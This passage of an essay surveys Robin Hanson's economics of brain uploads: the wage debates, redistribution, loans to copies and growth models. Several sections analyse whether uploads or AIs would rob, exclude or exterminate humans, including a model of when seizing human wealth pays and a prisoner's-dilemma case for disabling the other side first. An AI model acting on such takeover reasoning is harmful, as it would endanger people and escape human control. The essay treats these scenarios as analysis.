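Ten years after Hanson's article appeared, the bioethicist James Hughes (not the Paul Hughes of the 1999 thread) attacked it on political grounds, calling its future a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson and Hughes argued about the article by e-mail in 2006 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hanson said he had been forecasting what would happen with little regulation, as economists usually do first, and not recommending it.

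James Hughes wanted the law to set different conditions for selection. It could limit the number of copies, forbid anyone to work more than 50 hours a week, and ban drugs or chips that made workers loyal. It could also give uploads the right to spend 30% of their processing time on themselves. He compared these rules to child labour laws, which gave parents less economic reason to have children and improved the lives of the children they had.

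Hanson replied that only population control "far more Draconian" than China's could keep upload wages high. For example, suppose a law sets the contract lawyer's minimum wage at 50,000 instead of 15,000. Clients then employ 2,000 lawyers instead of 6,667, so 4,667 copies never exist. James Hughes accepted that consequence because he thought only existing people have rights. Hanson thought the lives of people who might exist should count for something.

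Hanson also doubted that anyone could enforce a minimum wage for uploads. He imagined that an upload's hardware costs $1 a year, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and a man called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. At the legal wage they would cost him $1 million a year, but if he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies won't report him, since they are in on the plan. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product must have needed. They would have to do this in every country, because otherwise he could move his computers to one with no minimum wage.

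James Hughes agreed that the law would need global enforcement, but expected surveillance to become much cheaper. He pointed out that a police force can't afford enough officers to catch every speeding driver, but cameras that read number plates could catch them all. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise wages to at most ten times the unregulated level. That limit depends on how likely a cheat is to be caught. John saves $990,000 a year, so if inspectors catch one cheat in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $9.9 million to deter him.

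A rule about rest would be easier to enforce than a high minimum wage, because breaking it saves less. If the lawyer has to keep 30% of her time for herself, each piece of legal work costs about 43% more, whereas the minimum wage in John's case is 100 times the cost of the hardware. John's copies still wouldn't report him for breaking a rule about rest.

James Hughes feared that selection would eliminate the uploads who wanted unions and minimum wages. If it did, support for a law restricting copying would shrink with each year that copying went unrestricted.

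The novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, preferred to change the incentives. Some animals produce vast numbers of young, most of which die, while others put more effort into raising a few. Brin suggested that a complex and slightly dangerous environment might lead uploads to raise a few offspring with care, or that a tax on rapid copying might have the same effect. The tax would work directly, by raising C. A complex environment is less promising because it rewards experience, which a copy of an experienced adult has from the start.

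### Would these lives be bad?

Hanson wrote in 1994 that poverty would not be bad from the uploads' own point of view. By choosing to copy themselves, they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents prefer children to a life of expensive leisure. Hal Finney objected in July 2000 that choosing to copy does not show this preference. Every upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand. Yet each could reasonably agree to make one or two more copies, since so few would hardly affect the wage, and the combined result would be an outcome that none of them wanted.

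Hanson answered that competition always hurts competitors, but that a lower price helps the buyer at least as much as it harms the seller. In a competitive market there is therefore no net loss, and the winners could in principle compensate the losers. This is standard economics, and Hanson was right that total wealth rises, but he was answering a different question. Finney's two groups of uploads earn the same total, a billion dollars, and the gain from cheaper labour goes to their customers. Finney was right that the uploads' choices don't show that they prefer this result.

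Some uploads could avoid depending on wages. Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, quotes Hanson's advice that someone with savings who limited her copying could make her few descendants very rich. Those descendants would live on investments, but the typical upload would belong to a family that had copied more.

Low pay might also buy more than it does now. Alexander's review describes Hanson's argument that a virtual world could provide a penthouse or a feast at almost no cost, and that uploads would have no hunger, dirt or disease. Time would be the scarce good, because an upload who earns only what her hardware costs must work most of the time the hardware runs.

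Bostrom considered how this would feel in *Superintelligence*, and a blog later reprinted the passage as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He warned readers not to imagine themselves in the job, because employers would not choose typical people to copy. Most people would be miserable working constantly and never seeing their families again. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the chapter, lists further considerations, including whether happiness helps people work harder. If it does, selection would favour happy workers.

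Selection favours whatever makes workers productive and willing to copy themselves, and enjoyment is only one thing that can do so. A person might agree to be copied because she thinks suffering is no reason to refuse life, or because she is wrong about how her copies will feel. As long as the copies work and repay their loans, her mistake doesn't reduce their number. The lawyer also decides before the copy exists, and the copy starts life in debt.

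The argument also assumes that someone asks for the upload's consent. Bradbury wondered in July 2000 whether an upload would have human rights or be "a simple slave mind". Hanson replied that a cryonics patient would be legally dead before the scan, and that most people at the time couldn't accept a conscious machine. Without legal protection, an upload's minimum would be whatever her owner chose to spend on her. In 1994 Hanson had warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves under torture. He therefore thought uploads might prefer physical bodies, with skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in.

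James Hughes asked Hanson whether he accepted what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. He was glad others had created him, and thought creating more lives worth living was good in the same way, though not so good that it settled every policy question. Hughes thought people should make future lives as happy as possible but had no duty to create more of them.

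Alexander granted that, if only happiness counted, it was hard to object to people who enjoyed working 18 hours a day all their lives. He objected anyway, comparing the prospect to *Brave New World*, where people are content and well fed but have lost much that readers value. Hanson replied in *The Age of Em* that farmers and hunter-gatherers would have found modern lives just as alien. He advised readers to consider the new era from the point of view of a typical resident before fighting to prevent it. But by his own argument, the residents would approve partly because people who approved were more likely to be copied.

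## Could humans and uploads share the gains and live in peace?

Hanson expected cheap copies to take most human jobs, but he did not think this had to make humans poor. In *Down and Out in Nanoland* (1990), he predicted that most copies would live close to bankruptcy, while people who entered the age of uploading with great wealth and avoided copying "may live like kings". In 1994 he argued that people without great wealth could do well too, and that uploads would have good reasons to leave them in peace.

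### How can wages fall and people get richer?

Hanson counted a person's future wages as part of their wealth, along with their savings, house and shares. Uploads would make those wages worth less, but they would make factories, land and companies worth more, because cheap labour would let the owners produce far more with them. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so anyone with enough wealth besides their future wages would gain more than they lost.

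Suppose, for illustration, that future wages lose 90% of their value and all other assets quadruple. The table shows four people who each start with 100.

| Future wages | Other assets | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 7 + 120 = 127 |
| 77 | 23 | 7.7 + 92 = 99.7 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.5 + 20 = 29.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Hanson's example assumed that most people split their wealth between wages and assets in about the same proportion. Real ownership is far less even, so most people can lose while total wealth rises. For example, nine people might each have 95 in wages and 5 in assets, while one rich woman has 500 of each. Their combined wealth would rise from 1,900 to about 2,316, but the nine would lose 70% of theirs. The woman could fully compensate them and still be about 416 better off.

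Hanson wanted people to protect themselves by trading part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Someone with 95 in wages who sold 25 of it would end up with the 127 in the first row. The law would have to allow such trades, and Hanson complained that tax rules encouraged people to put their savings into a single house. People also have to sell while most others still think uploads unlikely, because once buyers expect uploads, they will pay very little for anyone's future wages.

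The shares also have to be in the right assets. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge pointed out that industrialists started with much less capital than the old landowners but soon overtook them, because factories earned more than land. If the first person's 30 is a house that only doubles in value, she ends up with 67.

Diversifying can't help if humans as a group own too little. If they have 80 in wages and 20 in assets, sharing everything equally leaves the average person with 88. Hanson thought that most wealth before uploads would consist of people's ability to work. His conclusion therefore depends on how far the assets rise, which depends on how much of what uploads earn reaches human owners.

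### Lending to copies

Hanson's main way to transfer those earnings was credit. When a copy repays the loan for its hardware, people who own shares in the lending company receive part of its wages. The contract lawyer's copy, for example, pays interest of 5,000 out of a wage of 15,000. If the hardware price halves, the copy pays 2,500 out of a wage of 12,500, so the lender's share falls from a third to a fifth. Humans would also benefit as clients, who get several times as much legal work for the same money, and as owners of the power stations and land that uploads pay to use.

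Lenders would need a way to make copies repay. Hanson suggested that they could refuse to lend to an upload if any other copy in her family had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. Suppose a copy can gain 50,000 by defaulting, while her family plans to make 1,000 more copies on credit and values each at 2,000. Her default would cost the family 2 million. The threat of that loss deters her only if she cares about her relatives or they keep watch on her. Grameen Bank in Bangladesh used a similar method, lending to groups of poor villagers and expecting each group to keep its members paying.

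Hanson noted that the law would have to permit these terms, which punish people for a relative's debts. Lenders would also have to tell dishonesty from bad luck. He expected successful families to send copies into ventures that would probably fail, and a rule that punished every failure would stop them.

### Who would pay whom?

In July 2000 Finney asked whether copying would still make everyone rich if the uploads' welfare counted equally and they too shared in any redistribution. He wondered if the riches had instead come from transferring the copies' value to people who were never copied. Hanson answered that some redistribution would leave every creature, upload or not, better off than if uploads were banned.

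Bradbury was not satisfied and asked what people would get in return for accepting competition from copies. Two days later, Hanson repeated that the winners from competition could compensate the losers. He admitted that "typically such transfers are not arranged", though taxes and court settlements sometimes provide them, and relied instead on private diversification. That would not protect people with nothing to diversify, who would still depend on help that others could afford but might not give.

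One member, Paul Hughes, had raised this problem in April 1998, when he told Dan Clemmensen that automation might starve people before they could share in the new technology. Clemmensen expected unaugmented humans to become economically obsolete. Max More was more optimistic in public. In McClellan's 1995 newspaper profile, *Up, up and away*, he denied that Extropians were elitists and said that the future they imagined would trickle down to everyone.

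Finney thought voters who faced losing their jobs would restrict uploads instead of waiting for compensation. Hanson called this plausible but said it depended on how well people had diversified and on how hard other countries would try to stop a nation that allowed uploads and made its citizens rich.

If voters forced politicians to act, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. In a footnote he added that, counted per copy, the tax would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich.

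The lawyer example shows how lopsided redistribution could be. Suppose a government wants to pay 50,000 a year to each of 1,000 displaced human lawyers. If clients still spend 100 million in total, it has to tax each copy 15,000 a year, which raises the wage floor to 30,000 and halves the number of copies to 3,333. Each copy lives on 10,000 and pays half her wage to support people who receive five times what she lives on. But the humans need food and houses, which cost far more than an upload's electricity.

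This was the difficulty when James Hughes demanded redistribution in the 2006 debate. Hanson asked him three times whom he wanted to take from and whom he wanted to give to, because the answer changes with the way one counts:

- Per individual, the members of large copy families are the poorest.
- Per family, they may be among the richest, because the family has so many members.
- Relative to the cost of staying alive, many humans are poor.
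- If people who might exist also count, the poorest are the uploads whom a law would prevent from existing.

James Hughes replied that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", whatever their number or form. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, and mentioned that Moravec had proposed extending Social Security to everyone in his book *Robot*. He also said he would welcome a plan to give mutual fund shares to people in both rich and poor countries. That plan would meet Hanson's condition, since everyone would own some of the assets that rise in value, and it would avoid much of the argument about who is poor.

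Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people, and thought a human's claim to help was much weaker if he refused to become a cheaper upload. James Hughes agreed, and compared such a person to someone who refuses treatment for a disability. The comparison doesn't work for anyone who holds the continuity view, because they believe that a scan would kill them.

James Hughes's second objection was about power. He owned mutual funds but still felt that "unaccountable elites" controlled his future, and he expected uploads to make inequality worse and harder to correct through politics. Hanson answered that his forecast could hold whether ownership was concentrated or widely spread, and that he had never predicted a ruling class of rich uploads. His answer fairly corrects *Citizen Cyborg*, but it leaves open who would make the laws on loans, taxes and property.

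Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need to be modified substantially. If every copy votes, one large family of copies can outvote a country and abolish the tax that supports its unemployed humans, but if no copy votes, uploads pay taxes to a government they can't influence. James Hughes suggested a two-chamber legislature, with one chamber representing personalities and the other bodies. The tax would survive unless both chambers voted to repeal it, though a large family of copies could still use the chamber representing bodies to block anything it disliked.

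### Would it be better to wait?

James Hughes said that if uploads made the economy double every couple of weeks, he would want strong regulation to slow the transition. Hanson had argued in 1994 that without a world government or firm international agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway. He also argued that computers would keep improving during a delay, so the eventual arrival of uploads would have more sudden effects and be more likely to cause military and social instability. He thought delaying nanotechnology would have the opposite effect, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and the eventual change would be smaller.

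He also thought delay would increase inequality among uploads, because it would help the first few dozen fill almost every job with their copies. Suppose a scan costs $100 million and the hardware for each running upload costs $1 million. Filling 1,000 jobs with copies of one person costs $1.1 billion, while using 1,000 different people costs $101 billion, about 92 times as much. If the hardware cost falls to $10,000 and a scan still costs $100 million, using different people costs about 900 times as much.

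But if the price of a scan also falls to $10,000, uploads of distinct people cost only about twice as much as copies. Hanson accepted this in July 2000, telling Bradbury that fairness would be more likely if scanning suddenly became cheap, though there might still not be enough kinds of work for billions of distinct uploads. He expected costs to fall gradually and copies of a few people to fill the niches first. Hanson (2000) added that companies would make most of the first uploads, because running an upload would become profitable before most individuals could afford a scan that left them alive.

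Hanson's case against delay assumes that politics would hold back brain scanning but not computing. A ban on uploading people might not slow either, since researchers also map brains for medicine and basic science. Delay would also give people time to buy assets and change the law on loans, as he advised them to do. Computers have improved enormously since 1994, but there are still no uploads. If he was right, the transition would be more abrupt now than it would have been then.

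### Why short people don't kill tall people

Hanson then considered whether uploads would refuse to repay their loans and seize everything. He compared this to short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people. Short people don't do this, partly because they know that blond people might be next and nobody can tell where the killing would stop. They also have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners.

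He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among humans, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, the sea or the attic. He thought it especially unwise to treat them as property or tax them very heavily. This limits his own fallback, because a tax that takes half of a copy's wage, as in the example above, would probably count as heavy. In a footnote he extended the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

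Height is a convenient example for him. Tall and short people grow up in the same families with no obvious line between them, so plotters would have trouble deciding whom to kill. But everyone would know who was an upload. An upload could also make a million copies of itself that would agree with it about the revolt, which a short man can't do.

Hanson returned to the argument in October 2009 in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asked why workers don't rob retired people, who produce little and own a lot. He answered that the robbery would be hard to organise, and that afterwards everyone would fear being in the next group robbed. He thought robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans than workers have to rob the retired, as long as the robots became powerful gradually and obeyed the same law as everyone else. A reader objected that genocide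 has not been rare in the past 200 years. Hanson could answer that the victims were often segregated first, but then human safety would depend on keeping humans and robots mixed.

A simple model shows when the fear of being next would deter uploads from taking humans' wealth. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and uploads divide the rest equally. If the uploads take everything, each one's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Suppose the theft also creates a probability p that each upload will later lose everything to a similar theft. Each upload's wealth is then, on average, (1 − p)/(1 − h) times what it was before, so the theft pays only if p is smaller than h. If humans own 1% of all wealth, a 2% risk of being next is enough to protect them, but if they own half, the risk must be at least 50%.

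If Hanson's first argument is right, it therefore creates a problem for his second, because humans who become rich from uploads are more worth robbing. But he expected people who avoided copying to own a declining share of total wealth, so the temptation to rob them would shrink over time. The early period would be the most dangerous because humans would own a lot, though uploads would also have the most to lose from fighting them.

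### Would faster minds keep the bargain?

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. They would want neighbours who respected property, and needn't care much what else those neighbours valued. He thought that if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable place from which to watch. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive among much richer neighbours. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom thought that humans who owned capital would become very wealthy, assuming property rights were strongly protected.

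Uploads could keep strict laws among themselves without extending their protection to humans. Nineteenth-century US courts protected settlers' titles to land that the government had taken from Native Americans, and the settlers didn't become noticeably less secure. Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the worry that powerful creatures would take a human's property whenever it was worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the human might produce. Grace had at first doubted that law could protect people from much stronger minds, but partly changed her view. In *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading group she later ran on Bostrom's book, she thought the risk of others stealing humans' property or manoeuvring it away from them was not so large.

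Copies could make such an exclusion easier to organise. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could act together politically without contracts or courts, and might override human values. A family that trusted all its own members and outnumbered everyone else would have little reason to fear being excluded next. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that uploads would still need property rights to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them. This gives rival families a reason to keep the law, but they would need another reason to extend its protection to humans.

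Speed is a problem too. For an upload who runs 260 times as fast as a human, as Hanson's 7-millimetre people do, a human's 30-year retirement lasts 7,800 years. Hanson suspected that uploads wear out after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. If so, the uploads who agreed to respect a human's pension might all have retired long before that human did, and their successors would have to honour a promise that was, in uploads' experience, thousands of years old.

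Hanson also placed humans and uploads farther apart in his later forecasts. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he expected cities of uploads to be toxic to ordinary humans, who would mostly live comfortably elsewhere on their investments. He had called this kind of separation dangerous in 1994. The two groups could still trade and invest with each other, but they would have fewer chances to become friends. Caplan complained on Econlib that *The Age of Em* contained very little about how biological humans would live.

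In the 2006 discussion, Russell Wallace preferred to keep humans and uploads apart. As James Hughes understood him, Wallace wanted a friendly AI to control the world and give humans and uploads regions where neither could interfere with the other. Hughes objected that this would be a benevolent monarchy unless people could replace the AI.

Like Hanson in his footnote, the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have more recently considered how humans could live in peace with AIs. They use game theory to argue that the two are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma under present law. Each side does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does, though both would lose heavily from the conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI that can keep what it earns has something to lose by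 fighting. This is close to Hanson's case for letting uploads lend and sell to everyone else, and it has the same weakness, since the AI must also expect humans to remain worth dealing with.

### Stolen copies and hidden workers

Hanson conceded that some uploads would never get the chance to live among humans, including stolen copies and the subjects of investors' experiments on values. He also noted that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, then restart the victim from an earlier state so that she would remember nothing. He thought uploads would be wary of travelling as data without strong cryptography.

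Giulio Prisco, invited to comment on the 2006 debate, took this danger more seriously than either debater. He imagined waking up chained to a metal chair that glowed white-hot whenever he worked too slowly, while the same thing happened to millions of his copies. He wanted laws against such torture and technology like the copy protection on films, but he expected criminals to break the protection.

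Brin, another commentator, said he would wait to discuss rights for simulated people until "our myriad cyber slaves" had helped save the Earth and feed every child. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson reported that most of his students wanted robots to be weak, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. A sarcastic blog post, *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?* (2009), recommended "mandatory robot sensitivity training" for the students.

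Companies would also have a motive to keep uploads apart from ordinary people. In July 2000 Hanson suggested that the first firm to own an upload might stop it from talking to ordinary people in human ways, so that customers would see only useful software. He thought a firm about to spend a billion dollars on a scan would look for someone "meek", who could accept a modest life, do the job without drawing attention, and agree to be switched off when necessary. Such workers would have no human friends and no property to lose in a revolt. To prevent one, the firm would depend on having chosen the right person and on meeting Hanson's condition that it treat them reasonably.

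## What happens when minds that can be copied enter a growth model?

Hanson's 1994 argument about wages covered one trade at a time. Four years later he modelled the whole economy. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (30 September 1998), he told the Extropians list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is undated, but a later bibliography lists it as Hanson (2001).

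The paper covers any machine that can do human jobs, "uploads or AIs". Hanson's 1994 argument depended on uploads arriving first, but the new model requires only a machine worker whose price keeps falling. It also omits the question of who would agree to be copied, because the price of hardware sets the wage.

The list spent much of that September arguing about Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed why he expected such rapid change. Finney suggested that if computers had billions of times humanity's total brainpower, the ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up for most of the past hundred thousand years without faster brains, and that computers had become enormously faster in the past century without much effect on growth. Even if total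 computing power determined growth, he thought, output might double only every two years. His own model gave a similar figure and explained why computers had made so little difference so far.

### How machines first help workers and then replace them

The simplest version of the model starts from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- Y is the economy's yearly output.
- A is the general level of technology.
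- L is labour.
- K is capital other than computers, including factories, roads and education.
- M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help workers but can't replace them.
- α, β and γ are the percentages by which output rises when labour, other capital or computers increase by 1%.

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. He chose diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

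Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U. People either consume output or invest it in K, M or U. A machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer of equal power. This price, P, falls at a steady rate set outside the model.

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L. Without machine workers, this equals αY/H, so wages rise in step with output per person. At this stage computers complement human labour, since buying more of them raises output and therefore wages.

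An investor could instead use a computer to do a human job. An extra computer adds γY/M to output in ordinary use and αY/L as a worker. While computers are scarce, ordinary use pays better and nobody builds machine workers. The two uses pay equally when M/H reaches γ/α. With Hanson's numbers this is 0.08, or eight computers, each powerful enough to do one person's job, for every 100 human workers. Beyond that point investors buy computers for both uses, and competition keeps the earnings equal.

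The wage then depends on what a computer has to earn to be worth buying:

wage = (I + p) × P

Here I is the yearly interest rate and p is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. The owner has to cover the interest and the machine's loss of value as cheaper ones go on sale. Suppose I is 50% and p is 35%, which is the continuous rate for a price that halves every two years. A machine that costs 100,000 must earn 85,000 a year. Two years later the same machine costs 50,000 and needs to earn only 42,500. A human who does the same job can't charge more, so human wages also halve every two years.

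Hanson compared computers to machines such as carriages, which made horses more useful, and cars, which later replaced them. The simple model leaves out the costs of electricity and repairs, so the wage can fall towards zero. Those costs would stop the fall at some point, but perhaps well below what a human needs to live on.

### Why output grows ten times faster

Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of general technology and h that of the human population.

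1. Output grows by a, plus each input's growth multiplied by its exponent.
2. If the interest rate is steady, other capital grows as fast as output, at g.
3. Computers grow faster, at g + p, because each year's investment buys more of them.
4. Human labour grows only at h, but machine workers are computers too, so once they exist labour also grows at g + p.

Solving for g gives one formula for each period:

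before: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The table gives the results as continuous yearly rates. The rows for wages and workers follow from the same formulas.

| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Grows 4.3%, doubling in 16 years | Grows 45%, doubling in 18 months |
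| Wages | Grow 2.8% | Halve every two years |
| Number of workers, human and machine | Grows 1.5% | Grows 80%, doubling in about 10 months |

The numerator grows fivefold because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper as well as computing. The denominator shrinks by about half because people can reinvest output in workers as well as in machines. Before the change, computers affect output only through γ, which is 0.02, so a century of faster computers had little effect.

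Wages fall while output grows rapidly because the number of workers grows by 80% a year and other capital by only 45%, so each worker has less and less equipment. The incomes of people who own a fixed fraction of the capital would still rise about as fast as output.

Being able to manufacture workers adds little to growth on its own. If computer prices stayed constant, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9% a year before machine workers and 4.3% after. Most of the tenfold increase depends on computers continuing to get cheaper as fast as they did in the 1990s, even when they make up most of the economy.

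The result is also sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by 20%, and slowed general technological progress to keep the earlier growth rate the same, the new doubling time fell below six months. He also tried letting technology improve with production experience. In that version, moving less than a twentieth of labour's share to machines ruled out steady growth, and output accelerated without limit. He preferred the simpler version because readers might otherwise suspect that the dramatic results came from a peculiarity of the model.

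Hanson cited his own projection from the history of world growth to show that an 18-month doubling time wasn't absurd. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he warned that the uncertainties were large. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, a rate at which it would take more than 20 years to double.

### Losing one job at a time

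In the simplest model, computers go from doing no human jobs to being able to do all of them. A second version ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do the fraction b of jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and humans do the rest. Total human wages are proportional to (1 − b)Y, so the average wage is proportional to (1 − b)Y/H.

Wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than the human share of jobs shrinks. If humans do 90% of jobs and lose one percentage point a year, their share shrinks by about 1.1% a year, so wages rise even with modest growth in output per person. If they do only 10% of jobs, the same loss shrinks their share by a tenth, and wages fall unless output per person grows even faster.

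To illustrate the transition, Hanson supposed that the human advantage over machines is three times as great in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in only about four years. Output per person more than doubles over that time, but humans end up with a third as many jobs, so their average wage falls by about a quarter.

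Wages recover if humans keep some jobs. Rich people might want to be served by a real person for the status it brings. Hanson calculated that if such jobs kept 5% of output, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with output. Even if wages first dropped to a fifth of their old level, they would recover within six years.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, returned to uploads and described their society in far more detail. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the book assumes that fast, cheap computers and brain scanners, along with good models of brain cells, will all exist later this century. In its scenario, between a few hundred and a thousand people are scanned, most exceptionally productive, and each becomes the ancestor of a clan that may have billions of members.

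An em that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human lives through nearly three years in a day. Hanson expected such speeds to change daily life. An hour's flight would take 40 days of such an em's time, as Scott Alexander noted in his Slate Star Codex review, so ems would seldom travel between cities. They would also do little long-distance trade, because goods might be almost worthless by the time they arrived. Hanson also drew on research showing that people today lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover 1% per minute of rest, so he expected ems to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks.

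In Hanson's baseline, the economy doubles every month, compared with about every 15 years now. After two years it would be nearly 17 million times as large. He expected the era to last a year or two, which a fast emulated mind would experience as thousands of years, before something else replaced it, possibly AI built from scratch.

The monthly figure comes from Hanson's estimate of how long today's factories and machine shops take to produce machines equal in quantity and value to those they contain. He put this at one to three months and thought innovation could shorten it. The growth model gave 18 months.

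Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs. The factory estimate is weak evidence about a whole economy, because a machine shop buys its steel, electricity and building from other firms, and all of these have to double too. In rich countries today, the capital stock is worth roughly two and a half years' output. If capital had to grow with output, an economy that consumed nothing and reinvested everything would take about 21 months to double. To double in a month, it would have to reproduce its entire capital from six weeks' output, so each machine or building would have to yield about 20 times as much as now. Ems who never slept could use a factory for four times as many hours as a 40-hour week allows. The remaining factor of five would have to come from faster or cheaper machines.

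Caplan had a different objection to the book's picture of society. He expected people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves. If so, he wrote in another Econlib (2016) post, at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. Compared with tenured social scientists who might have tried the same thing, he put the book at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for its number of forecasts. This criticism hardly affects the growth result, because output in Hanson's paper grows equally fast whether investors lend to independent machine workers or own them outright. But if ems were slaves, most of the book's forecasts about clans, friendship and love would be wrong.

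### Was Alexander's criticism a side issue?

Alexander admired the book but doubted that ems would arrive before human-level AI. He accused Hanson of holding the two technologies to different standards. Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers typically expected human-level AI within 50 years, and relied instead on his own informal conversations with experts. He cited a few enthusiastic futurists on brain emulation, but no survey of neuroscientists. He also used a study of government spending on crop research to argue that more research funding would do little to speed up AI.

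Alexander also thought the history of technology suggested that AI would be built from scratch rather than by copying brains. Engineers built cars without copying muscles, and the Wright brothers' aircraft didn't flap its wings. Hanson had dismissed a sudden takeoff by a single AI as a comic-book plot, and Alexander replied that a future full of ems who fall in love and take holidays was closer to science fiction.

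In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander had accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus, what would happen if cheap ems came next. He considered the likelihood of that scenario a side topic and claimed less expertise on it. In the book, he had expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and for at least 10% overall. If those figures are his best guesses rather than minimums, he thought his assumptions had roughly a one-in-three chance of holding.

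The reply describes the book fairly, but a reader preparing for the future needs to know whether the book's assumptions are likely. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so Alexander's doubt looks well founded. The 1998 model would still apply, because it doesn't require the workers to be ems, but the book's chapters on how ems would live depend on the workers being copies of people.

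They also depend on nobody finding a way to strip a human mind down to its useful parts. Rafal Smigrodzki debated this with Hanson in June 2016 on a successor to the Extropians list. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the brain to decades-old financial software for which only the machine code survives. He thought it would be very hard to extract a general-purpose program from many such examples. Smigrodzki answered that the analogy was risky because ems wouldn't be much like today's software. If Hanson was right, employers would have to keep most of a person's mind to make use of that person's skills.

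Alexander also worried about what growth would be for. He imagined companies replacing their workers, managers, investors and finally their customers with programs, until programs sold batteries to other programs and no human was involved. He called the result an "Ascended Economy". Its output could still double every month, so a high growth rate is no evidence that anybody benefits.

### What if some work can't be copied?

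Recent growth models mostly cover AI built from scratch rather than emulated from brains, but they apply to Hanson's question of what happens to growth when people can manufacture workers. They differ mainly in how they treat bottlenecks, the jobs that limit output in the rest of the economy.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, or "compute". He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. If bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, doesn't grow, either output can't keep growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, can stay fixed without limiting growth elsewhere. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, and humans may keep some of the supplementary work. From then on, output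 grows at the same rate as compute.

In this model, wages stop growing but don't collapse. A worker's labour is worth as much as the output of the compute that would replace her. If doing a nurse's daily work takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit adds 30 cents to output, she can't earn more than $300 a day however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because total income keeps growing while wages don't.

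Restrepo also argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as before. A representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If moving there would raise total output, an efficient economy would already have moved them.

In Hanson's model, wages halve every two years because machine workers also need factories and roads, which grow more slowly than the workforce. In Restrepo's main model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so adding machine workers never causes a shortage of equipment. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about the zone without AI fails if its workers have to compete with AI for land or other finite resources. They surely would, since land occupied by a data centre can't also be farmed. But he adds that AI might increase the supply of energy and even land.

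Restrepo's growth rate is also partly assumed, because he takes the growth of compute as given, whereas in Hanson's model people invest part of output in computers. Restrepo finds no runaway growth even when AI does all scientific research, but only because a richer economy in his model doesn't build compute any faster.

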